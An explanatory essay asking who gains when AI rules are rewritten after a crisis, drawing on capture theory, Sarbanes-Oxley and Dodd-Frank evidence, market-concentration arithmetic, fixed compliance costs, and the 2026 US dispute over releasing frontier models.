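# Who gains when AI rules are rewritten after a crisis

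## The question and how a gain can be measured

Governments often rewrite rules after something goes wrong. A bank failure, a contaminated medicine or a large leak of personal data makes the old rules look inadequate, and legislators under pressure to act commonly add steps such as an audit, a filing, an approval before sale or a deadline for reporting accidents. AI has now reached this stage. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a race in Washington to regulate the most advanced AI models, with officials relying on shortcuts and on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. People disagree about who gains when governments make rules this way.

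A common answer is that large firms gain, because they understand the new rules first and can best afford to obey them. On this view, incumbents, the firms already established when the rules change, gain ground on their rivals even when legislators meant to restrain them. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, a commentary from a Washington think tank that favors limited government, attributes this to ordinary business strategy, not conspiracy. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, puts more weight on fear, arguing that a new technology inspires wonder, then alarm, then hurried laws that entrench the leading companies.

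People across American politics share this worry. In September 2026 Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, called the AI companies the fathers of their own regulation. Five days earlier Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, had argued in the left-leaning New Republic that AI needs regulating but that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, should not supply the solution. People who design regulation share some of the concern. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes a mathematical scheme for making AI providers prove their compliance, and warns that this burden of proof may raise the cost of entering the market and strengthen well-funded incumbents. These views make the claim worth testing, but they are not evidence that it is true.

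The claim mostly concerns procedural reforms, which add steps a firm must follow without directly banning or requiring an outcome. Suppose a company's chatbot exposes thousands of users' medical questions. A legislature could forbid chatbot makers to store such questions, or make them pay for the harm a leak causes. A procedural reform would instead require every chatbot maker to write a security plan, hire an outside auditor once a year and report any leak within three days. A company could take all three steps and still leak data, or break the law by skipping the audit even if its data stayed secure.

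That gap between the steps and their purpose leaves room for compliance arbitrage, which means gaining an advantage by meeting the letter of a rule, or moving just outside its scope, while defeating its purpose. The chatbot maker might look for the most lenient auditor. If the audit duty starts at a million users, it might split its service between two companies with 900,000 users each. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) mentions two more routes: moving the activity to a country with lighter rules, and redesigning it so that the risk remains but is harder to see. A company that stops collecting medical questions to escape the audit also steps outside the rule, but this isn't arbitrage because it removes the danger too. Nor is it arbitrage if a company wins customers by learning the rule quickly and obeying it honestly.

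### Who might gain

Seven groups have something at stake, and a gain means something different for each.

| Group | What would count as a gain |
|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | Higher profit or market share; rivals that never enter; access to regulators and draft rules before others have it |
| Smaller developers | Exemptions that let them undercut larger rivals; a certificate that makes customers trust a little-known firm |
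| Publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | Freedom to keep publishing; users who leave models that carry heavier duties |
| Companies that use AI in their own business | Better information about what they buy; suppliers that bear more of the legal risk |
| Auditors, lawyers and consultants | Fees from clients whom the law obliges to buy their services |
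| Governments | Early access to new models; information and authority; a visible response to the crisis |
| The public | Fewer accidents and more privacy, without higher prices or less choice |

Profit and market share can move in opposite directions. A reform may cost a leading developer millions and still help it, if the same reform costs smaller rivals more in proportion to their sales. Blocked entry is harder to observe because companies that never opened have no accounts to examine.

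The public's gain may be the hardest to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and finds that they record costs to firms but no benefit to privacy, because privacy benefits do not appear in firms' accounts. An economist who counted only profits and market shares would find the same losers whether or not the law had protected anybody. Incumbents and the public can also gain together. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the Conversable Economist's account of work by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two American examples. The requirement to prove new medicines safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, may both have made people safer while burdening small companies most.

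### Capture and the public interest

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry over the public. In the classic statement of the idea, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few firms with a great deal at stake will organize to influence how the state uses its power to compel, while millions of consumers, each with little at stake, will not. An industry can seek subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, restraints on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought that an industry would usually prefer control over entry to cash, because new firms would turn up to share the cash. People who cite Stigler against AI rules tend to leave out his observation that small firms have more weight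 in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received only 3.8 percent. The theory therefore predicts a gain for the industry, but not necessarily for its biggest members.

The opposing public-interest view holds that governments regulate because the public wants them to correct markets that work badly or unfairly. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, objected that its supporters could not explain how a public wish turns into a law. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, later defended the public-interest view from experience. In Lancieri and Zingales's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), he called Stigler's general rule "a kind of fairy tale". Car makers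 fought the 2014 requirement for rearview cameras, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year, but the officials imposed it because they judged it would do more good than harm. Sunstein accepts that companies sometimes seek a rule requiring what they already do, so that cheaper competitors cannot undersell them, but adds that such a rule may still leave society better off.

Peltzman, who studied under Stigler, takes a middle position in the same collection. He argues that industries often resist new regulation, then play a prominent part in how it works. If that is right, an AI company's opposition to a bill is weak evidence about whether the company will benefit from the law.

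Showing that a firm benefited does not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things: an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift. A benefit alone could come from coincidence, a regulator's mistake, or a rule that serves the public well and happens to help the firm. They quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for winners is almost certain to succeed, since every regulation redistributes income. Engstrom (2013) adds that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what policy would have been without it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak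 capture, where industry influence reduces the rule's benefit but the rule is still worth having. Most of the numerical evidence on compliance costs and market shares can show who gained but rarely shows intent.

The two questions are easy to confuse, even in Stigler's own statistics. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and the limits were looser in states where the average railroad haul was longer. Stigler took this as a sign of railroad influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that hauls may just be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so the looser limits could reflect lower risk rather than railroad influence.

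### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure how much a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives a range from near 0 for a market of many firms of similar size to 10,000 for a single firm. American competition authorities generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that.

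Take four AI developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If a new audit duty drives the smallest firm out and the other three keep their relative sizes, their shares become about 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent, and the index rises by about 580 points to 3,580. American authorities presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points.

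The size of the jump depends on where the departing firm's customers go. The index reaches 3,800 if they all choose the largest firm, but only 3,400 if they all choose the 20 percent firm, in which case the largest firm's share does not change. Researchers therefore need to read the index together with the individual shares. The index also fails to capture blocked entry. Suppose the audit duty drives no firm out but deters a newcomer that would have taken 10 percent of the market by drawing a tenth of each of the four existing firms' shares. The index stays at 3,000, so a researcher comparing the years before and after sees no change, although the index would have fallen to 2,530 without the duty.

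### Two problems of proof

Many markets were already concentrating before anyone reformed them. The R Street Institute reports that the number of American community banks fell 30 percent, from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019, and blames the Dodd-Frank Act. But American banks had been merging and closing since the 1980s, so some of those 2,052 banks would have disappeared anyway, and we cannot tell how many from this figure alone. Markets may also concentrate without new rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute today's concentration in search, cloud computing and app stores to the government's failure to regulate them.

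The usual remedy is a comparison group of similar firms or markets that did not face the reform. If the HHI rises from 3,000 to 3,580 in the reformed market and from 3,000 to 3,400 in a similar market next door, the estimated effect of the reform is 180 points, not 580. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two markets would otherwise have moved together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study by Demirer and colleagues that applied this method to the GDPR, comparing European firms with American ones. Such a comparison will probably be harder for AI, because the largest developers sell much the same models everywhere and may adjust them for all their customers at once.

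Even a well-measured effect may have nothing to do with a crisis. Some of the most useful evidence comes from laws that no single crisis caused. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Several studies suggest that the GDPR helped large suppliers. If so, haste cannot be the explanation, because the law took six years to arrive, and the cost of adapting to any new rule might be enough to explain the gain.

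To isolate the effect of haste, a researcher would want to compare a rushed law with a slow one on the same subject. California's 2018 privacy act and the GDPR come close to such a pair, though California was rushed by a threatened ballot initiative rather than an accident. According to Dickinson, legislators passed the act quickly to head off the initiative, relying partly on wording from lobbyists, and the law ended up with vague definitions and exceptions that favored industry. Dickinson also argues that large companies could absorb its compliance costs more easily than small ones. The exceptions may well be a product of the rush, but the difference in compliance costs would have existed even if California had taken six years to pass the law.

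## Who writes the rules in the months after a crisis

Legislators who want to act within weeks of a disaster rarely have time to write a law from scratch, so they use text that somebody already has. California's legislators did this when they used lobbyists' wording in the 2018 privacy act. This may favor whoever has a draft ready, and later whoever is still paying attention when officials settle the details.

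After a visible failure, public opinion often shifts, and lawmakers want to pass something before the next election. Political scientists call this moment a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, people who have promoted a proposal for years, can now present it as the answer to the new problem. The legislature then often passes a law that leaves many of the hard questions to government agencies. Dodd-Frank contained more than 300 provisions that authorized agencies to write new rules. Writing the rules takes years, and the companies that must obey them stay interested after most voters have stopped following the issue.

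### The dispute over Sarbanes-Oxley

American scholars have argued for two decades about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, one product of this process. Congress passed it after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business averaged 29 percent between 1997 and 2001 and fell to 20 percent by June 2002. The House passed a bill in April, and the Senate passed one in July, after the WorldCom fraud had come to light. President George W. Bush signed the act on July 30, about three months before congressional elections.

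Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, called the act emergency legislation and argued that Congress had responded to a new scandal with old proposals. Arthur Levitt, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had spent years trying to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. In November 2000 he settled for a partial ban, and opposition forced the SEC to leave out two services, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. Congress banned both twenty months later. It gave even less scrutiny to a ban on company loans to executives. The House and Senate bills only required companies to disclose such loans until the Senate, without debate, adopted an amendment that prohibited them.

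Romano's more serious charge is that Congress ignored existing research suggesting the measures would not work. The act requires every member of a listed company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, to be independent of management. Romano collected sixteen studies of such committees. Ten found that full independence did not improve a company's performance or the honesty of its accounts, one gave inconsistent results, and she considered three of the other five too flawed to rely on.

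The evidence is a little weaker than that count suggests. Seven of the sixteen studies are dated 2003 or later, so legislators could not have ignored all of them in 2002, although some may have circulated earlier as drafts. The researchers also looked mostly at companies that had chosen their own committees. Romano acknowledges that such studies cannot establish cause and effect, and thinks this helps her case, since well-run companies may prefer independent directors. But the studies provide little evidence about the companies a mandate would change most, those that would never have chosen an independent committee themselves.

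Her account doesn't fit the simple story that haste favors large firms, because the rush helped the people who had prepared, and in 2002 they happened to be the industry's critics. Advocates of corporate reform, most of them close to the Democratic Party, supplied the text. Accountants and business lobbyists would normally have resisted, but the disgrace of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had weakened them. Republican legislators, who were more sympathetic to both groups, dropped their own bill because they feared voters would see them as obstructing reform. Accounting firms then lost a line of business.

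Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, defends the act and maintains that corporate governance improved, but accepts that the drafting was uneven and that legislators did not vet the text in the usual way. Brown thinks critics attacked the act so fiercely because it rejected a belief common among law professors, that competition between the states already improves corporate law. The economist Oliver Hart was closer to Romano, suggesting in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009) that regulation often comes from the public's need for action after a crisis rather than from sound principles, and giving the act as an example.

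John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defends crisis legislation on different grounds. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea, close to Stigler's, that small, cohesive groups such as banks usually defeat large, scattered ones such as investors. A crisis interrupts this pattern because ambitious politicians find it worthwhile to organize on the investors' behalf. Coffee admits that the resulting laws often contain flaws, but says legislators and regulators usually remove them quickly.

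Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about what would have happened without the rush. Romano compares Sarbanes-Oxley with a more careful law, while Coffee compares it with no law at all. Romano proposed making the governance rules optional and requiring a periodic review of any law that Congress passes in an emergency. On Coffee's theory, such a review would take place just when the industry had reorganized and the public had stopped watching, and the sound provisions might be lost along with the bad ones. Nobody can observe the American economy of 2003 without the act, so this disagreement is hard to settle with data.

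One provision that both sides criticize shows that the trouble may start after the legislature has finished. Section 404(b) required a company's auditor to "attest to and report on" management's own assessment of its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Congress passed the act in a hurry, but the most expensive part came two years later, in 2004, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act had created, turned this requirement into a full audit of the controls. The cost fell heavily on smaller companies. The board soon relaxed its standard, and in 2012 Congress exempted newly public firms that it called emerging growth companies.

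### What happens once attention fades

Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve. Politicians pass a strong law in the heat of a crisis, agencies implement it with growing hesitation, enforcement softens, and eventually the legislature repeals parts of it. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) traces the pattern to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when Parliament forbade joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter. The South Sea Company supported this law to eliminate competition. The example fits his cycle badly, since Parliament acted in June 1720 and the company's shares collapsed only in the autumn, but it is an early case of an established firm backing a rule that kept newcomers out.

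Dodd-Frank fits better. In a clear case of compliance arbitrage, American banks escaped some of its derivatives rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries whose obligations the parent bank did not guarantee, because the regulator treated such trades as outside its jurisdiction. Regulators drafted elaborate limits on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. The SEC wrote a rule letting shareholders nominate directors on a company's own ballot, but the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sued, and a court struck it down in 2011. The law also placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the first figure was probably too low and the second may be too high.

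The erosion was much faster than after the crash of 1929, when the main banking and securities laws survived for about half a century. Coffee attributes the difference partly to the subject of the rules. The public understands fraud and dislikes bailouts, but few voters have an opinion about how large a bank must be to endanger the financial system. Consumers, borrowers and politicians of both parties also like easy credit, which gave the industry an appealing argument for looser rules. Even groups that usually speak for investors, such as pension funds and unions, may side with the banks when a rule threatens lending and jobs. In Europe, where no single party can control the whole legislative process, governments were slower both to tighten the rules and to loosen them.

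The rollback did not always favor the biggest firms. Raising the supervision threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets relieved the banks in between but not the largest ones, so medium-sized and large regional banks gained relative to them. Stigler observed that small oil refiners did better in politics than in the market, and the same may be true here. The evidence that organized industries win after a crisis is considerably better than the evidence that their largest firms do.

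### Who wrote and who got a meeting

To see who was still paying attention, several researchers counted letters and meetings. After Dodd-Frank became law, the agencies carrying it out volunteered something they do not normally have to disclose: records of whom they met before they had even proposed a rule. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used these logs to study the Volcker Rule, the part of the act that stops banks from trading for their own profit and restricts their investment in hedge funds. (Her title comes from an angry citizen's letter, spelling included.)

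A council of financial regulators invited public comments for thirty days and received roughly 8,000. Of these, 7,316, or 91 percent, were nearly identical copies of a form letter circulated by a group of public-interest organizations. Private citizens wrote another 515 letters of their own. *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers* (2011), a blog post on these comments, put the average public comment at 86 words, excluding the form letters. Most demanded that regulators adopt or enforce the rule but did not discuss how. The remaining 200 or so letters came from everyone else, including the financial industry, whose submissions were long and carefully researched.

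The meetings were more lopsided, with financial institutions, their trade associations and their law firms accounting for about 93 percent of contacts with five federal agencies. Krawiec also found more agreement within the industry than press reports had led her to expect. She calls this evidence only of attempted influence, because she studied the period before the agencies published a proposal and could not compare what the banks asked for with what they got.

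Expertise can come from outside the industry. Occupy the SEC, a working group of the Occupy Wall Street protest movement, included former finance professionals and lawyers. It filed a comment that described loopholes in the draft Volcker Rule in detail, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*. The group was unusual because it had people who understood the trades and were willing to write about them unpaid.

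In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues extended the count to all of Dodd-Frank. They gathered all 264,709 comments on proposed rules from 239 rulemakings at seven agencies and identified more than 6,000 organizations among the commenters. Wealthier organizations commented more often, even among similar organizations such as banks. To measure success, the researchers checked whether language from a comment appeared in the preamble of the final rule, where the agency explains its decisions. Wealthier organizations also did better on this measure, but organizations with more members did not.

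The legal and technical sophistication of the comments explained a large share of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of it. If sophistication is the reason, as seems likely, limits on donations would change little at this stage of writing AI rules, and paying for lawyers and engineers to help poorer groups might change more. The measure of success is imperfect, because an agency uses the preamble to answer comments it rejects as well as those it accepts. A match therefore shows that officials took a concern seriously, but they may not have acted on it. Earlier work on SEC rules by Steven Rashin, one of the co-authors, found no relation between an organization's resources and its ability to win changes.

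The rules on debit card fees show how a small firm can be exempt and still lose. Dodd-Frank capped the fees large banks could charge shops per transaction, and exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks feared that the capped fee would become the market rate for everyone, and their trade association asked the Federal Reserve to make the card networks keep a separate, higher fee for exempt banks. The Fed declined. While developing the rule, its officials had held several individual meetings with Bank of America, JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and large regional banks, but had not met any small bank individually. Carpenter and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of the decision, though the Fed may well have had other reasons.

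*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a newer study, points in a similar direction over a longer period. It used a language model to code more than 65,000 comment letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The views of well-resourced groups tended to match the text of the rules. Ordinary investors' views matched the agency's behavior mostly when it abandoned a rule, which suggests that the public may find it easier to stop a rule than to shape one.

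### Washington and the AI laboratories, April to August 2026

The American AI rules of 2026 began with a warning from Anthropic, which announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities and posed corresponding risks. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their most capable models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

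Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two related Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, and it withdrew them entirely. OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it offered only a limited preview to about twenty partners officials had approved. The same day, the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

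In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but a senior AI executive also described the result to Politico as "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

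Anyone can read a published rule, though doing so costs money. In the summer of 2026, a company could find out what the government would accept only by asking officials or watching how they treated others, so personal access mattered a great deal. When Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and makes its own models, had a concern about a competitor's product, it went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. His department does not regulate software, but he was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it. A small developer that had such a concern, or was the subject of one, would probably not have known whom to call.

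Customers with access also gained. For at least twelve days, about twenty organizations could use GPT-5.6 while their competitors could not, and nobody outside the process could see how officials had chosen them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that approves one political party as a trusted partner before an election but not the other. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, but an outsider would have difficulty finding out because the rules are unpublished.

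Still, the first company to suffer was a leading laboratory. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it had the lawyers and staff that are usually said to help large firms gain from regulation. But it was on bad terms with this government, because the Department of Defense had been fighting it in court since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress suspects that the dispute influenced the export controls, but allows that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI, which had accepted the official request, received clearance in under two weeks. Good relations with officials seem to have mattered more than size, and firms whose models were too weak to attract attention lost nothing.

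The companies disliked the improvised system enough to ask for formal rules. Executives told Politico that it was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and an adviser to several laboratories said that companies were "walking on eggshells", afraid that lobbying too hard would lead to export controls on them. A trade association official described a coordinated push to get Washington to codify a framework. A leading developer may want regulation because it would burden rivals, or simply because it wants to know in advance when it can sell its product. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, since both lead to the same request.

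### The drafts that companies supplied

A former Commerce Department adviser said the government was improvising because it had earlier dismissed AI risks and so had neither prepared nor hired experts. The companies had text ready. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Anthropic followed eight days later with a framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal soon afterward. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three men's plans, each of which borrows from an existing regulator.

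| Chief executive | Existing model | Who would decide | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft | A federal agency | Block a model's release from its first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Review models voluntarily at first; later perhaps make approval a condition of sale |
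| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs | An international forum led by the United States | Certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to models and markets as leverage |

All three want outsiders to test the most advanced models before public release, and would leave weaker models alone. They differ on who should have the power to block a release. Amodei's essay called for the government to be able to block a model when independent assessments found unacceptable risks. Two days later, the government blocked his company's models without any such public process.

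Hassabis's plan gives the leading companies the most obvious route to influence, because they would pay for the body that sets their standards. Altman's plan might do the most to close markets, because a company or country without a certificate could lose access to models and customers. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and government specialists that certification would require, and that startups and publishers of open models would find the process much harder.

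*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause. Under the blueprint, a federal center would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not stop the release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. An understaffed center would therefore do little to constrain OpenAI and its peers. The blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks with federal tests, and Khan warns that Congress could cancel those laws years before the tests exist.

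Other choices in the blueprint would give developers considerable control. Each large developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, decide what to black out as a trade secret, and hire an outside auditor to check that it had followed the framework. The center would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. "Safety" would cover only extreme dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, leaving out the privacy, fraud and discrimination problems that would impose regular costs on a company selling AI products. Khan thinks this narrow focus is defensible and also convenient for the developers.

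OpenAI's blueprint says that a framework should not lock the industry's present structure into law, but Khan objects that nothing in the blueprint would ensure this. It leaves the size threshold undefined and does not settle who pays for compliance, so the audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a startup just as it grew into the top tier. She also questions the need for a private auditing industry when there are only about five frontier laboratories, since government staff could perhaps assess them faster and more independently.

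### The capture charge and a set of interviews

In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, repeated a charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. He said the company uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which removes startups and open models as competitors. He also said that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and that the delays would give China an advantage.

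Amodei answered that everything depends on what a rule contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would work similarly. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided largely with Amodei. He wrote that food safety law probably does suit large restaurant chains better than small ones, but that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

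Amodei's reply answers part of the charge. An exemption protects a small company while it stays small, but it doesn't help a company that is about to become a serious rival, which is the one a leading developer would most want to stop. Kahn's restaurant example doesn't help much here either, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Sacks's argument also has a problem, because Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires an actual shift in policy, not just a benefit. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed any of the rules he was complaining about, and the federal action that had affected Anthropic most was the withdrawal of its own products.

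Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, looked for capture more systematically. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy specialists, including two current or former congressional staffers, five researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans or people who worked on Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each person a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the co-authors then coded the transcripts independently.

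| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

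Most of the specialists feared companies would get weak rules or none, nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Only three mentioned the use of policy to affect competition. Most also thought American AI policy had not yet been captured. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common an opinion is, and a printed list may have prompted people to mention channels they would otherwise have left out. But the interviewees gave specific examples. One former congressional staffer described how companies like to move an argument into technical detail, where a legislator's office feels it is losing to people who have all the statistics. That resembles what Carpenter and colleagues later found in the Dodd-Frank comments.

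Some of the interviewees' reasoning is now out of date. One said that AI companies were not trying to build barriers to entry through regulation because they had not yet managed to commercialize their products. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so it now has a large market position to defend. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant because so few newcomers could afford a billion-dollar training run anyway. This argument still has some force for newcomers who want to train a frontier model, but much less for companies that would compete with smaller or cheaper models.

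The former staffer also mentioned the motive that Sunstein concedes, that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. OpenAI proposed an annual audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety framework, which would come close to doing that for a company that already has a framework and the staff to run it.

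## Why the same rule costs a small firm more

An annual audit like the one OpenAI proposed could favor large companies even if nobody had a head start, because much of its cost doesn't depend on how much a company sells. Economists call that part the fixed compliance cost.

Let F be the fixed cost in dollars a year, R the company's yearly revenue, and v the cost that comes with each extra dollar of revenue. The rule costs the company F + vR in total, so its burden as a share of revenue is

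F/R + v

Suppose a law requires every chatbot company to hire an outside auditor and a compliance officer, for $400,000 a year. It also requires each company to review customer complaints, which costs half a cent per dollar of sales.

| Yearly revenue | Fixed part (F/R) | Part that grows with sales (v) | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 20% | 0.5% | 20.5% |
| $20 million | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
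| $200 million | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| $2 billion | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.52% |

The gap between the smallest and largest companies comes entirely from F. If the law required only the complaint reviews, all four companies would pay the same half cent per dollar.

F also raises the smallest size at which a business is worth starting. Suppose a chatbot company keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for computing and other costs that grow with sales, and spends $1 million a year on engineers and an office however much it sells. Without the law, it breaks even at $4 million of revenue. The audit and the compliance officer raise that to $5.6 million, and the complaint reviews add about $0.1 million more. A founder who expected to reach $5 million would have started the company before the law but not after it. In general, the break-even revenue is (K + F)/(m − v), where K is the other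 fixed costs and m is the margin on each dollar of sales.

The largest company pays too, and it profits from the rule only if it gains enough business from companies that close or never open. In the example, it spends $400,000 on the audit and the officer and $10 million on complaint reviews. If prices stayed the same, it would need about $42 million in extra sales to earn that back. If the law required only the audit and the officer, it would need $1.6 million, less than the revenue of a single rival with $2 million in sales. A large company is therefore most likely to profit from a rule when nearly all of the rule's cost is fixed.

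The disadvantage mostly disappears if F is small, if firms share it, or if a small firm can buy compliance cheaply. If a hundred $2 million firms licensed the same model and split the $400,000 cost of checking it, each would pay $4,000, or 0.2 percent of revenue. A supplier that charges by the customer or by the hour in effect turns F into v. Legislators can also exempt small firms, although some firms then stay small to keep the exemption.

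Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a young company can afford. An AI laboratory with $2 million in sales and $1 billion from investors could easily pay for the audit, even though its burden by this formula is 20 percent.

### Internal-control audits after Enron

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the provision on internal controls, took effect in 2004. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared what companies paid their auditors that year. Among companies that had carried out section 404, those whose shares were worth $75 million or less in total paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion.

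Section 404 explains only part of that ninefold difference. Small companies already paid proportionally more in 2003, and GAO found that the ratio between the two groups stayed roughly the same in 2004, although the gap in cents widened. Comparing small companies with one another gives a better idea of the section's own cost. Of 2,263 companies worth $75 million or less, the 66 that had implemented it paid a median of 35 cents more per $100 of revenue than the rest. That group is small and may not be typical, since most companies of that size could still wait to comply.

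Audit fees also leave out many of the costs of compliance. GAO surveyed smaller companies that had complied, and 158 of 591 replied. Of these, 128 had hired a second accounting firm or a consultant, paying between $3,000 and more than $1.4 million. Some chief financial officers and their staff had spent up to 90 percent of their time on compliance before the first report, and nearly half the companies had postponed or canceled improvements to their operations. Some of the cost was one-time, because many companies were documenting their controls for the first time, even though a 1977 law already required them to have some.

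Some companies avoided the cost by ending their reporting to the SEC. The number that did so rose from 143 in 2001 to 245 in 2004. Of those 245, 130 gave cost as a reason, and roughly 75 of the 130 mentioned Sarbanes-Oxley by name. The 245 were only 2 percent of all public companies, and small by any measure. Almost a quarter of the companies that stopped reporting between 2003 and early 2005 were not trading on any market.

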